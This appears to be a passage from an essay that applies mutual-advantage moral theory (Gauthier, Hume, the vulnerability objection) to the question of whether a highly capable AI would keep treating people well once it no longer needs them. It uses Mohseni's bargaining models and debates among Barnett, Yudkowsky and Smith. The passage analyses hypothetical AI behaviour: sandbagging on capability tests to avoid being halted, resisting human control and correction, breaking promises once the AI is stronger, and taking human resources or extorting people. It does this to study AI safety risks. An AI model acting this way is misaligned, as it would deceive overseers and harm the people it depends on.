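The formula also makes cooperation harder to justify as a partner becomes less useful. If u′ stays at 1/3 while u″, the value of mutual cooperation, falls from 2/3 to 0.4, p/q must exceed 15 instead of 3 in an evenly split population. If u″ falls to u′, no ratio is high enough, however well people read each other. A constrained maximiser holds back in order to share in the benefits of cooperation. She has no reason to hold back with someone who can't provide any, so she behaves as a straightforward maximiser would.

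### Where the bargaining starts

Agreements also depend on what each side has before it starts to bargain. Gauthier describes masters who keep slaves by force. Guards and whips are expensive, so both sides could gain if the masters dismissed the guards and the slaves kept serving voluntarily. Suppose the masters get 6 under slavery and would get 9 under this deal, while the slaves get 1 and would get 2. Both sides do better than under slavery, but if the slaves would have had 5 without the masters, they have no reason to keep serving for 2 once the guards have left.

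Gauthier therefore limits the positions from which people may start to bargain. He adapts a condition from John Locke's theory of property, usually called the *Lockean proviso*. According to Lehning (1990), in *Right Constraints?*, it forbids anyone to worsen another's situation unless that is necessary to avoid worsening their own. "Worsen" again means to make worse than the no-interaction baseline. The slaves would have had 5 without the masters, so the masters have violated the proviso, and bargaining can't start from slavery.

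The proviso doesn't require anyone to help. As Lehning notes, Gauthier distinguishes worsening a person's situation from failing to better it. If I push you into a river, you are worse off than if I had not been there, but if I walk past while you drown, you are as badly off as you would have been without me. Such a rule would forbid the strong to rob a helpless person but would allow them to let that person starve.

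Even the protection against robbery may not extend to the helpless. Gauthier argues that people have reason to respect the proviso because others will not willingly keep agreements that begin with coercion or theft. This reason applies only to those who hope to make agreements with the people they might otherwise rob. The strong have no such hope when dealing with someone who has nothing to offer, so they lack this reason to respect the proviso.

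Gauthier accepted that his theory does not cover everyone. In a passage that Sugden quotes, he says that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". The philosopher Peter Vallentyne adds future generations and children to the list. As Van Schoelandt (2022) reports in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, Vallentyne explains that, for Gauthier, these groups offer able adults no benefit beyond what those adults can get unilaterally. This condition excludes even a very useful animal such as a horse, because its owner can put it to work without its agreement.

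Gauthier did not think these exclusions refuted his theory. He replies to readers who find them intuitively wrong that moral intuitions can carry little weight "if morality is to fit within the domain of rational choice". If he is right that the only defensible morality is one that self-interested people have reason to accept, then morality does have these exclusions, however unwelcome they are. His opponents are more certain that we owe something to a disabled child than that Gauthier's starting point is correct, so they reject the starting point.

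### The vulnerability objection

Philosophers call this the *vulnerability objection*. Peter Vanderschraaf, a game theorist and philosopher who defends a mutual-advantage theory, defines the vulnerable as people whose own efforts can't add to what cooperation produces. Sugden notes that Vanderschraaf's examples include infants, old people with dementia, and people with severe disabilities from birth.

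The difficult case for these theories is someone who has never been able to contribute and never will be. Other cases are easier. People who are asleep can't contribute either, but they will be worth dealing with tomorrow. Someone who expects to become frail can buy insurance, and, as Van Schoelandt points out, justice between contributors already includes making insurance companies pay out. Some people contribute in ways that are easy to overlook, such as caring for relatives without pay.

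Brian Barry, in *Theories of Justice* (1989), objected that Hume's account makes justice disappear where power is very unequal, which is where people ordinarily think it is especially important. Lina Eriksson (2024) similarly writes that many people find it deeply unjust for a society to leave its severely ill or disabled members to die, to live in misery, or to depend on the changeable goodwill of others. Hume's weak creatures would depend on such goodwill even if everyone around them were kind.

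The objection also applies to people who can contribute only a little. If the terms of cooperation depend on bargaining power, those with less to offer can expect less, even when their needs are greater. John Rawls wrote that giving to each "according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. On this view, a theory that included everyone in the bargain could still be unjust to those with little bargaining power.

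Allen Buchanan, in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990), attacked the idea that rights depend on contribution. On what he calls *subject-centred* theories, people have basic rights because of something about them other than their power to help or harm, such as their needs. Buchanan also argued that the ability to contribute depends partly on how a society organises work. A man who can't learn to read may be a full contributor in a farming village but unemployable in an economy of offices. Who counts as a contributor therefore depends on the form of cooperation a society has already settled on, and a theory that considers only what contributors owe each other can't be used to judge whether that choice was fair to the people it excluded. Contributors might even benefit from keeping others uneducated, if that meant fewer people with a claim to a share.

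In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum traced the problem to a confusion of two questions: who designs moral principles, and for whom they are designed. Social contract theories tend to assume that the principles protect the same people who negotiate them. It makes sense for only those who can negotiate to take part, but it does not follow that only they have claims the results must respect. A mutual-advantage theorist could reply that people acquire claims through the bargain, so an excluded person has no earlier standard to appeal to, but this restates the view that Nussbaum rejects.

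### Can the theory let them in?

In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Vanderschraaf (2011) argues that critics who say these theories exclude people with nothing to offer take for granted that only people who can and do contribute may benefit from a system of mutual advantage. His later book *Strategic Justice* (2019) identifies justice with conventions. Weithman (2021) writes in *Justice & its motives* that people follow these conventions because each sees that doing so is in her own interest. For Vanderschraaf, it can be in each contributor's interest to follow a convention that also protects people who contribute nothing.

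His argument uses a game that Sugden explains by adapting a game of Sugden's own. In some working-class communities in Britain before the welfare state, workers took up a collection when one of them was sick. Suppose there are ten workers, and each week one of them, chosen at random, falls sick. Each of the others gives 1, and each gift is worth 3 to the sick worker. A worker who refuses to give loses her good standing, and gets nothing if she falls sick before she has regained it by giving again. Now suppose that one of the ten, Tom, can never give, but the rule treats him as always in good standing.

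In nine weeks out of ten, an able worker gives 1, or 0.9 a week on average. In the tenth week she is sick and receives eight gifts worth 24 in all, or 2.4 a week on average. Her net gain is 1.5 a week compared with having no scheme. When Tom is sick, she could save 1 by refusing to give, but she would then risk getting nothing from the others if she fell sick soon afterwards. Giving is in her interest if there is at least a 40% chance each week that the scheme will continue for another. Everyone can therefore support Tom out of pure self-interest.

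Tom can't punish a worker who neglects him, but her able workmates can, by treating neglect of Tom as an offence against the scheme. They could equally well have adopted a rule that left him out. Each able worker would then contribute in only eight weeks out of ten and gain 1.6 a week instead of 1.5. Self-interest can sustain either rule once it is in force, but if the able workers could choose between the rules together, and cared only about themselves, they would exclude Tom.

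Sugden doubts that the arrangement that includes Tom counts as mutual advantage. If mutual aid grows out of understandings between pairs of self-interested people, such as two farmers who help each other with the harvest, nobody would have come to such an understanding with someone who could not give aid. He thinks Tom is more likely to be included in other ways. People who already accept that everyone who isn't sick should contribute could easily come to think that everyone should contribute *if they can*. Or they might think it inhumane to refuse Tom the benefits of a scheme whose entry requirements he can't meet through no fault of his own. Self-interest and the opinion of workmates would then keep the rule going.

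How far this answers the objection depends on what the critic is claiming. Van Schoelandt separates three versions of it. If the critic says that a mutual-advantage system *can't* protect the vulnerable, one possible case is enough to refute her, and Vanderschraaf has supplied one. If she says that such a system doesn't *guarantee* their protection, she is right, and defenders have to argue that a guarantee is too much to ask of a theory of justice. If she says that protection is *improbable*, whether she is right depends on conditions that nobody has yet studied closely. One of them may be how many people are unable to give. In the example above, including Tom takes very little from each able worker, but if six of the ten were unable to give, the able ones would do no better with the scheme than without it.

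A critic might also object that, as Van Schoelandt notes, a system could deliver benefits to vulnerable people without owing those benefits *to them*. If a worker fails to give when Tom is sick, she breaks a rule her workmates rely on, and perhaps only they have grounds for complaint. But many people would say she has wronged Tom.

Christopher Morris tried to fill this gap in *Moral Standing and Rational-Choice Contractarianism* (1991). People who have moral standing in their own right, because others gain by cooperating with them, often care about people who lack it. They may refuse to cooperate without an agreement that protects their children or a disabled brother. The people they protect then acquire a *secondary* standing, and others owe them duties. This seems a fair description of how many parents would bargain. But secondary standing protects only people who have a sponsor. An orphan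 whom nobody loves has no one to insist on her behalf, and she needs protection at least as much as a child with devoted parents.

Sponsors may also be badly harmed by their concern. If others can see that a mother will accept almost any terms that keep her son safe, they can offer her bad ones. Gauthier, whom Van Schoelandt cites on this point, worried that fellow-feeling can expose people to exploitation. This is one reason he modelled the parties to his agreement as having no concern for each other. He wanted rules that people could accept even without affection, so that no one could use their affection against them. That aim is attractive, but assuming no concern removes the one motive the helpless could rely on.

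One could add sympathy to the theory. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, describes Vanderschraaf's principles as those that rational, self-interested agents would choose. But according to Van Schoelandt, Vanderschraaf allows for people who also care about others and their community. If enough of them care about Tom, a rule that includes him is to their advantage because it gives them what they want. The theory then protects Tom only because it assumes that people care about him, and it would exclude him if too few did. Eriksson considers several answers to the vulnerability objection and concludes that none of them solves the problem.

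### What game theory can't settle

Payoffs can include concern for others, so game theory can describe both a woman who makes sacrifices for a helpless stranger and a man who doesn't care enough to make them. Both act rationally by their own preferences. The theory takes those preferences as given, so it can't be used to show that the man ought to care more.

A theory of morality as mutual advantage can sometimes justify caring about others. If kind people are recognisable and attract better partners, a person has an instrumental reason to become kinder if he can. Hume made a similar argument when he asked what desires a man would choose if he could shape his own disposition. He recommended benevolence because it is pleasant to feel, leaves agreeable memories and wins other people's goodwill. But if someone could enjoy all these benefits while caring only about people who were useful to him,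 he would have no reason of this kind to care about anyone else.

Hume believed that this limit applies to all reasoning about what to do. In his example, a man says he exercises to stay healthy, and he might say he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful. But he can't give a reason for hating pain, because he doesn't want to avoid it for the sake of anything else. He can use reason to work out how to get what he wants, but on Hume's view, reasoning alone can't make him want it. Kant disagreed, but if Hume is right, a person who has no concern for the weak, and nothing to gain by protecting them, has not made any error in reasoning.

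Game theorists have had more success explaining how moral practices arise. Ken Binmore, in *Natural Justice* (2005), argues that a sense of fairness evolved because it helps people settle on one of the many possible equilibria of their repeated dealings without a fight. Brian Skyrms, in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), studied populations whose members meet in pairs to divide a cake. Each demands a share, and if their demands add up to more than the cake, neither gets anything. Strategies that earn more become more common. A population in which everyone demands half is stable, since anyone who asks for more gets nothing, and anyone who asks for less gets less. This might explain why so many people find equal shares fair.

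The same model has another stable outcome, in which half the population demands two thirds of the cake and the other half demands one third. A greedy individual gets two thirds in half of its meetings and nothing in the rest, so it averages one third, which a modest individual gets every time. Someone who demanded half would succeed only against the modest half and average one quarter. So if explaining a practice were enough to justify it, we would have to approve of this greedy and wasteful arrangement too. Also, every player in the cake game can leave the other with nothing by demanding too much. Equal division evolves among individuals who all have that power, and the model doesn't explain why anyone would share with a person who lacked it.

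Sugden thinks critics often ask Hume for something he never tried to provide. He reads the *Treatise* as a work of experimental psychology that explains why people feel bound by certain rules. It can explain why workers would include someone like Tom in their scheme, why they would then have an interest in continuing to support him, and why they would disapprove of anyone who didn't. Sugden asks what more anyone could want to know. But suppose an able worker proposes dropping Tom and points out that each remaining worker would gain a tenth of a unit a week. She could accept Sugden's whole account of where their rule came from and why they feel bound by it, and still ask what would be wrong with changing it.

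## What happens to the reason to cooperate when the AI stops needing people?

An AI that no longer needed people would be in the position of Tom's able workmates, and humanity would be in Tom's. But people might have no able allies to punish the AI for neglecting them. They would then have to rely on what they could still offer the AI or do to it.

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three ways in which greater intelligence might make an AI treat people better. Kindness might serve the AI's other goals, the AI might have a lasting disposition to be kind, or it might value human welfare for its own sake. They argued that none of these was likely in a highly intelligent AI unless its designers worked to bring it about.

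Their argument about kindness as a means to other goals starts from the familiar incentives of returned favours, reputation and punishment. According to LessWrong's *Benevolence*, a reference entry that Fox helped to edit, these make benevolence useful to an AI only while people have roughly as much power as it does. (The entry also doubts that a powerful AI would go through the change, which it credits Kant with describing, from valuing benevolence as a means to valuing it for itself.)

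Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports a talk in which Fox argued that when agents don't care about others, their benevolence comes from other people's capacity to monitor, punish and reward them. Fox suggested that people might not have this capacity over a superintelligence, and used horses as an example because they don't have it over us. Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Cannon objects that the animal rights movement is gaining influence, so Fox may have taken too narrow a view of how people treat animals. But that movement exists because some people care about animals, whereas Fox was discussing what happens when the stronger party doesn't care.

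Reciprocity requires each side to have something the other wants, which is not quite the same as "roughly equal power." The town's technicians had leverage over a far stronger AI while it needed their repairs, and two equally strong parties may have nothing to trade. AIs might therefore go on reciprocating among themselves long after they stop doing so with people. An AI could then have an excellent reputation among other AIs while treating people badly.

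### Dividing the resources

Mohseni makes the condition more precise with a model of two parties dividing a stock of resources. The work is a single-author preprint. Mohseni discloses using the AI model Claude for literature review, mathematical analysis and drafting, and reports having reviewed the proofs independently. The main results are short enough to check by hand.

People get a share x of the resources, and the AI gets the rest. The AI's capability, κ, is how much of its goal it achieves per unit of resources when fully productive. For the pi-calculator, κ would be a number of digits. As before, θ is the fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without human help. People keep helping only if they get at least x̄, the share that sustains human labour, institutions and infrastructure. In the town, x̄ might cover the technicians' food, housing and tools.

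People would need a different share of resources, x_h, to be as well off as they were before AI. This share may be small, because AI could help them do more with what they have. In Mohseni's calculations, the human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources people hold and s is how productively they use it. Before AI, people have all the resources and s is 1, so their payoff, b_H, is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. If AI raises s to 5, x_h is 0.2, because 5 × 0.2 is also 1 and so gives the same payoff.

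Suppose the AI doesn't care about people and they can't damage it. If κ = 100, θ = 0.7 and x̄ = 0.05, the AI would produce 70 without people. If it gives them a quarter of the resources, it uses the other three quarters at full productivity and produces 75. The people's payoff is 0.71, above 0.632, so both sides gain.

Now let θ be 0.9. The AI would produce 90 without people, so it won't give up more than a tenth of the resources to get their help. They need a fifth to be as well off as before, so no division benefits both sides. In general, the AI gains only if x is below 1 − θ, and people gain only if x is above x_h. They also stop contributing if x is below x̄. A mutually beneficial share therefore exists only if

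**θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)**.

In this example, θ must be below 0.8.

Capability does not appear in this condition. If κ rose from 100 to 1,000, the AI with θ = 0.7 would produce 700 without people and 750 with them, so it would have the same reason to trade as before. Greater intelligence alone would therefore not make an AI indifferent to what people could offer, contrary to a suggestion on LessWrong. Whether an AI had reason to pay technicians would depend on whether it needed them, not on how intelligent it was. Mohseni expects greater capability to make AI more independent, but this is an assumption of the argument, not a result of the model.

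Exchange can last longer if people need less. If s were 50, they would need only 2% of the resources to be as well off as before, and a mutually beneficial share would exist until θ reached 0.95, where x̄ becomes the limit. But when θ is 1, exchange fails for any value of s, because the AI loses output by giving people anything. Comparative advantage, the idea that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, might be a reason to expect θ to stay below 1, but on its own it doesn't show that θ would stay low enough for exchange to work.

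Even if some share would benefit both sides, they may not agree on it. If the AI can dictate the terms, it will give people just enough to keep them working or just enough to stop them from refusing the deal, whichever is more. With s at 5, a share of 0.05 gives people a payoff of 0.22, about a third of what they had before AI. They will accept this if they would get even less without a deal, however badly the AI needs them. Hens are in a similar position, because farmers need them but they can't hold out for better terms. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from the online supplement to a book on superintelligence, describes how factory farms focused mainly on egg count put hens in very unpleasant conditions because that was the cheapest way to get the most eggs.

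Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. A mutually beneficial share existed in 62.3% of them, but an AI that did not care about people agreed to one in only 36.8%. The difference is due to the AI's bargaining power. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose for the parameters, so they are not probabilities. In another calculation, the AI's independence and bargaining power rise together. Exchange stops leaving people better off than before AI when θ is only about 0.34, although a mutually beneficial share exists until θ reaches 0.67. The numbers would differ if independence and bargaining power rose along a different path, but people could lose out well before an AI became independent.

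People can also gain leverage by threatening damage, which γ again measures as a fraction of the AI's full output. The AI then prefers an agreement to a breakdown if people's share is between x̄ and 1 − θ + γ. If θ is 0.9 and γ is 0.15, it would give people up to a quarter of the resources, which is more than the fifth they need. Suppose they settle on 22%. The AI then produces 78, compared with 75 after a breakdown and 90 if there were no people. Mohseni doesn't call this mutualism, because the AI would be better off without them.

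The threat of damage would be people's only leverage over an independent AI. The AI would accept a deal that left people as well off as before only if γ were above x_h. If x_h were 0.2, people would have to be able to deprive the AI of more than a fifth of everything it could produce, and their ability to do damage would have to grow as fast as the AI did.

### How much care would be enough?

If the AI neither needs nor fears people, they will do well only if it cares about them. Mohseni represents this care as a weight, α, between 0 and 1. The AI's payoff is (1 − α) times its goal output plus α times the human payoff. At α = 0, its payoff depends only on its goal output, and at α = 1, only on the human payoff.

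Suppose θ is 1. Giving people the share x_h costs the AI κx_h of its goal output and gives them a payoff of b_H. By the AI's own weighting, this is better than giving them nothing only if αb_H is greater than (1 − α)κx_h, which rearranges to

**α > κx_h/(κx_h + b_H)**.

An AI with less care than this would rather give people nothing than restore what they had before. This much care is necessary under any method of bargaining, but it may not be enough. An AI that dictates the terms stops giving when, by its own weighting, the next unit of resources would do more for its goal than for people. Since people benefit less from each further unit, this AI must care more to give as much as x_h. The required weight is κ/(κ + m), where m is the rate at which the human payoff rises at x_h. With s = 5, m is about 1.84.

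| Capability, κ | Least care needed under any bargain | Care needed if the AI dictates the terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The numbers depend on the units, so 0.97 doesn't mean "97% benevolent". If someone counted digits of pi in hundreds, the AI in the last row would have a κ of 1, and the least care it needed would be 0.24, though it would make exactly the same choices. Comparing rows is safer, because all three use the same units. As capability rises and everything else stays the same, the AI has to give up more of its goal to give people their fifth, so it has to care more to be willing to do it.

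This is true only if the AI always has a use for more resources, which Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. It requires that as the AI's capability grows, the value it gets from an extra unit of resources rises without limit relative to the value people would get. An AI that wanted only a billion digits of pi would not satisfy the premise. Mohseni examined 294 combinations of parameters in which the AI had high independence and bargaining power and a breakdown would cause people great losses. The median care required was 0.984 if the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability and 0.511 if it didn't.

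The premise also fails if people's needs shrink fast enough. Suppose κ rises from 1 to 10 while s rises from 5 to 50. People then need only 2% of the resources, and the least care required stays at 0.24. Mohseni replies that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce the amounts only up to a point. That seems right for human bodies, but how much an AI would have to give up to meet those needs also depends on what else it could use.

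An AI with modest goals might still not care enough about people to let them correct it. In an extension of the model, people value both consumption and control over the AI, and control gives them some chance of changing its goal. Suppose they value the two equally, and the AI would fully achieve its goal if nobody interfered. If full control gave people a 10% chance of correcting the AI, it would accept their control only if α, which measures how much it cares about people, was at least 0.17. With an 80% chance, α would have to be at least 0.62. The AI has to care more when oversight is more effective, because accepting it is more likely to change the AI's goal.

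### While the AI still needs people

As Cotra noted, AI systems in late 2026 still rely on people for chips, electricity and repairs. People also direct the research, at least in that developers decide which models to train, copy and retire. Mohseni names two developments that would end this dependence: AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. Until then, people have leverage, but how much depends on whether they control something the AI can't get elsewhere. If several towns could each repair the chip factory, they would undercut one another until each got no more than it would if bargaining failed. In one of Mohseni's examples, the 5% of people who control a scarce input need no care from the AI until θ passes 0.92, while everyone else needs a level of care, α, of 0.81 when θ is only 0.5. The 0.81 figure depends on the assumption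 that the majority also has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict.

People would have difficulty using their leverage now to secure good terms for later, because a party growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. Mohseni takes this *commitment problem* from work by James Fearon and Robert Powell on why states go to war.

Suppose the AI wants the town's technicians to build robots that will replace them. If they refuse, the town and the AI will each go on getting 5 a year. If they agree, there will be 40 a year to share, and both sides would do better if the town got 8 and the AI 32. But once the robots are running, the AI will no longer need the technicians, and the town would get only 2 a year if the two sides stopped cooperating. The AI could then offer the town 2 and keep 38. The technicians can foresee this, so they refuse to build the robots, and both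 sides stay at 5.

Even if the AI sincerely intended to pay the 8, this would help only if the technicians could tell, and if the intention would survive the AI's gaining the power to break its promise. Gauthier's constrained maximiser would keep the agreement, but the technicians would need to be sure that the AI was one. A device that made the AI pay would also solve the problem, but it would have to bind an AI that might one day outwit whoever enforced it. The AI would also have less reason to accept such a device as its bargaining power grew. Mohseni concludes that people should build commitment devices while they can still halt the transition.

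Care can solve the problem too, but a moderate amount can make it worse. In an example Mohseni computes across a range of possible later conditions, people halt the transition, at a loss to both sides, in 65% of the conditions when the AI has no care. The figure rises to 86% when the level of care, α, is 0.8, then falls to 43% at 0.99 and zero at 0.998. A moderately caring AI gives people a very good deal at first, so they have more to lose by letting it become independent, and it doesn't care enough to keep the deal going afterwards. The percentages are specific to this example, but it shows that an AI's generous treatment of people today can be a poor guide to how it will treat them later.

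The same problem arises when people try to learn about an AI from how it behaves. While the AI needs the town, it will deliver electricity whether or not it cares about the townspeople. Suppose the townspeople think it equally likely to be caring or indifferent. Over several years, a caring AI would be certain to deliver every month, and an indifferent one would have a 95% chance of doing so. If the AI delivers every month, they should raise their estimate that it cares from 50% to only about 51%. They would learn more from a case where it could have gained by cheating, had no reason to fear the consequences, and still didn't cheat. Such cases may be rare while the AI depends on people, and they may be hard to stage because the AI might suspect a test.

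People may not know when the AI is about to stop needing them. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI that wants to continue has reason to perform badly on tests. If continuing is worth 10 to it and the tests catch 40% of the AIs that hide their ability, hiding gains it 6 on average, and it will hide if the drawbacks of hiding are smaller than that. In Mohseni's model, this is true of both caring and indifferent AIs, provided that highly capable ones are not too common. Catching an AI hiding its ability would therefore not show that it was hostile. Mohseni advises against deciding whether to halt an AI based on its capability alone.

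### Would it have a reason to harm people?

Bostrom's point that land, energy and matter are useful for almost any final goal is part of *instrumental convergence*, the wider claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means, such as resources and power. *Instrumental Convergence?* quotes a passage from his 2014 book in which he includes eliminating potential threats among these means, and he thinks people might be among the threats. *Instrumental Convergence*, another page of the online supplement that discusses hens, suggests that a superintelligence would also prefer fast, reliable plans that it controlled directly. People could then be in its way just because they are hard to predict.

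These motives change in different ways as people grow weaker. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* and the discussion below it, Barnett (2024) argues that an AI that could easily destroy people would have less reason to do so. He says hunter-gatherers almost never threaten a modern person's goals because they have so little influence. If they controlled the world's major governments and had policies we strongly disliked, we might have reason to oppose them. He thinks people will likewise become easier to eliminate as AIs take over the economy, but eliminating them will matter less.

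This is a good reply to the claim that the AI would attack out of fear, but it works less well against the claim that the AI would attack for resources. Suppose the town's land is worth 3 to the AI, the townspeople would do 4 worth of damage if it left them alone, and it would lose 10 by fighting them. Attacking would gain it the land and prevent the damage, a benefit of 7. That is less than the 10 it would lose, so it leaves them in peace. Years later the townspeople are much weaker. They could do only 0.5 worth of damage, but the AI would lose only 1 by fighting them. The benefit of attacking is now 3.5, so the AI has reason to attack. Barnett is right that it has less to fear from them, but the land is worth as much as before and is easier to take. If there were equally good land elsewhere, so that the town's was worth only 0.2, the benefit would be 0.7 and the AI would still have no reason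 to attack.

Barnett recognises that people often kill wild animals that don't threaten them, for example by clearing a forest, because protecting the animals would be costly. He doubts that AIs would treat people this way. Unlike wild animals, people can negotiate, but negotiation does little for a party with nothing to offer or withhold. The AI also wouldn't need to use violence because, as Mohseni points out, it could outbid people for land, energy and materials. Someone who could no longer afford electricity would be worse off even if the AI broke no laws and never thought about them.

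Barnett also argues that bargaining would usually be better for both sides than conflict. One commenter in the same discussion accepts this but thinks the bargains would turn into extortion. AIs could demand payment for not starting a damaging war, and their demands would grow as war became less harmful to them and people had less to offer. In the end, AIs might offer people a painless death if they didn't resist. Both sides would prefer that to a war, so it would be an improvement by the standards of bargaining theory. Barnett replies that the economy creates enough value for people to be better off than if AIs had never existed, perhaps with a comfortable retirement, though he concedes that he hasn't fully defended this. Mohseni's model shows a gap in that defence, because a more productive economy could give everyone more, but what people actually get depends on their leverage or on the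 AI's care for them.

More hopefully, an AI might keep people in case it ever needed them. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* compares people to bees, whose welfare humans have an incentive to improve because of what bees do for them. The AI's incentive would depend on its being unsure that it could do without people, and would weaken as that doubt shrank. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that losing people would reduce its output by a tenth. Its expected loss is a thousandth of its output, so it would give up at most a thousandth of its resources to keep them. That might be plenty for a small reserve of skilled people, but an AI that kept people only as insurance would have no reason to support more of them than it needed for that purpose, or to treat them better than it had to.

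A powerful AI might give up almost nothing by sparing people. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spare humanity using much less than a trillionth of its resources, with much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from people. The commenter argues that even a tiny preference for people to live, or to die, would therefore outweigh anything the AI could gain by taking their resources. Mohseni agrees that once people have no leverage, what matters is whether the AI cares about them, but thinks that an AI with insatiable goals might need to care a great deal to spare them.

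Much of this disagreement depends on whether a small fraction of the AI's resources is a small loss by its own values. Suppose an AI controls a trillion stars and could use the Sun as well. If it wants to compute digits of pi and values every digit equally, it loses as many digits by giving up the Sun as it would if it had only one other star, and a slight concern for people might not outweigh that loss. But suppose its goal has diminishing returns, with a payoff that grows with the natural logarithm of the number of stars it uses. Giving up the Sun would then lower its payoff by about 0.69 if it had one other star, but by only about a trillionth if it had a trillion others. In the second case, even a very slight concern for people could be enough to save them.

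## Would human work still be worth paying for?

Mohseni found that trade stops benefiting both sides once θ is high enough, but this doesn't establish how high θ could go. Some economists think that even a very capable AI might always do slightly better with people than without them. Their main argument is *comparative advantage*, which David Ricardo used in the early nineteenth century to explain trade between countries.

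Suppose the AI and the townspeople both make batteries and pumps. In an hour, one of the AI's machines can make 20 batteries or 4 pumps, and a worker can make 1 battery or 2 pumps. The machine is better at both, but it could make 5 batteries in the time it takes to make a pump, while the worker could make only half a battery. Economists call this forgone output the *opportunity cost* of the pump. The worker's opportunity cost is lower, so the worker has the comparative advantage in making pumps.

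Suppose the AI needs 20 pumps and has ten machine-hours to spend. On its own, it spends five hours on pumps and five on batteries, and ends up with 20 pumps and 100 batteries. If it buys the pumps from a worker for 2 batteries each, it can spend all ten hours making 200 batteries, pay the worker 40, and end up with 20 pumps and 160 batteries. The worker spends ten hours on the pumps and earns 40 batteries, four times as many as the worker could have made in that time. The AI makes both goods faster than the worker does, but it isn't independent, because it would lose 60 batteries if the worker disappeared.

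### Smith's case for human jobs

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) hopes that comparative advantage will keep people in well-paid work, and thinks much of that work could be like today's. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still employs the secretary, because typing would take time he could spend making deals.

Readers took this as a promise. In the version he reposted with a preface two years later, Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith stresses that he claimed only that such a future was possible. That future depends on something limiting the amount of AI without limiting people in the same way. His main candidate for this limit is computing power, or *compute*. In his example, a certain amount of compute could produce $1,000 of value by doing a doctor's work for an hour, or $2,000 by doing an electrical engineer's.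 A human doctor produces only $200 in the hour. The owner of the compute should still use it for engineering and leave the patient to the human, because using it for the doctor's work would mean giving up $2,000 to make $1,000.

Smith thinks this would remain true however abundant compute became, because a richer society would find more valuable things to do with it. He is probably right that compute would always have some other use, but we can't infer from this what the human doctor would earn. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no law of economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

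### What a worker uses up

The battery example assumed that the worker would be there whatever the AI did. But workers use land and energy, and the AI may have to spend attention supervising them. At 2 batteries a pump, the worker saves the AI five machine-hours and producing the payment takes two, so the AI gains three. Suppose the land, energy and attention needed to keep this worker for ten hours could instead run another machine for four hours. The AI would then gain more by ending the deal and running the machine.

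A lower wage might save the job. At 1 battery a pump, the AI would gain four machine-hours from the deal and be indifferent between the worker and the extra machine. At half a battery, the least the worker will accept, the AI would gain four and a half machine-hours. If the same resources could run a machine for more than four and a half hours, no wage would suit both the AI and the worker.

Smith makes an exception for cases like this. Horses were still good at pulling things when motor vehicles arrived, but people had better uses for the urban land that stables took up and for the work of tending the animals. In the same way, he says, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until most people couldn't afford fuel or even food. He hopes that other bottlenecks will keep compute scarce. The cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years while energy prices have changed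 little, so extra energy alone may not add much compute. If those bottlenecks aren't enough, he expects governments to restrict AI's use of energy or tax its owners.

Unlike gains from trade, taxes and restrictions protect people only if governments can control whoever runs the AI. Smith also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, though he worries that they might not. The town's neighbour keeps its own profits, and it is far from clear that anybody could tax it.

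In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) expects Smith's exception to be the normal case, though he doesn't mention Smith. He is responding to the view that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of its energy to leave a gap for Earth's sunlight. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Offering the AI something in exchange for the sunlight is like trying to sell Arnault a cookie for $77. Even if a cookie is worth that much to him, he won't pay $77 if he can buy one for less elsewhere.

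Yudkowsky accepts Ricardo's arithmetic. He works through an example with hot dogs and buns in which trade saves the more productive country 1 of its 26 hours of labour and the less productive one 5 of its 50. But he objects that this arithmetic assumes everybody's labour will continue to exist. It doesn't show that people could use $77 worth of sunlight to produce more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could produce with it directly. It also didn't show that European settlers would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land.

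This seems right as an account of what comparative advantage implies, and Smith concedes as much in his exception. Whether an AI would want all the sunlight is a separate question. Yudkowsky argues that companies will keep replacing undemanding AIs with more tenacious ones, because tenacious ones solve harder problems and earn more. But a system can be tenacious at a task without always having a use for more energy. Stockfish, the chess program he mentions, plays tenaciously but doesn't try to capture the Sun's energy. He thinks, however, that an AI with many different goals would probably have at least one that a little more energy could always advance.

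### Wages after full automation

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo asks what would happen to wages if compute could do every kind of work and its supply kept growing. He counts energy and machinery as part of compute, so this includes physical work. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading his model as a formal version of the argument that AIs would keep trading with much weaker humans.

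In the model, a worker is worth the compute that their work saves. Suppose it takes 10 units of compute to do what a worker does in an hour, and each unit adds $2 to the economy's output. That worker can earn at most $20 an hour, because anyone asked to pay more would use compute instead. People might keep some kinds of work to themselves, perhaps including hospitality and live performance, but the same ceiling would apply to their pay. According to Restrepo, such work stays unautomated only because its wages are too low to make automating it worthwhile.

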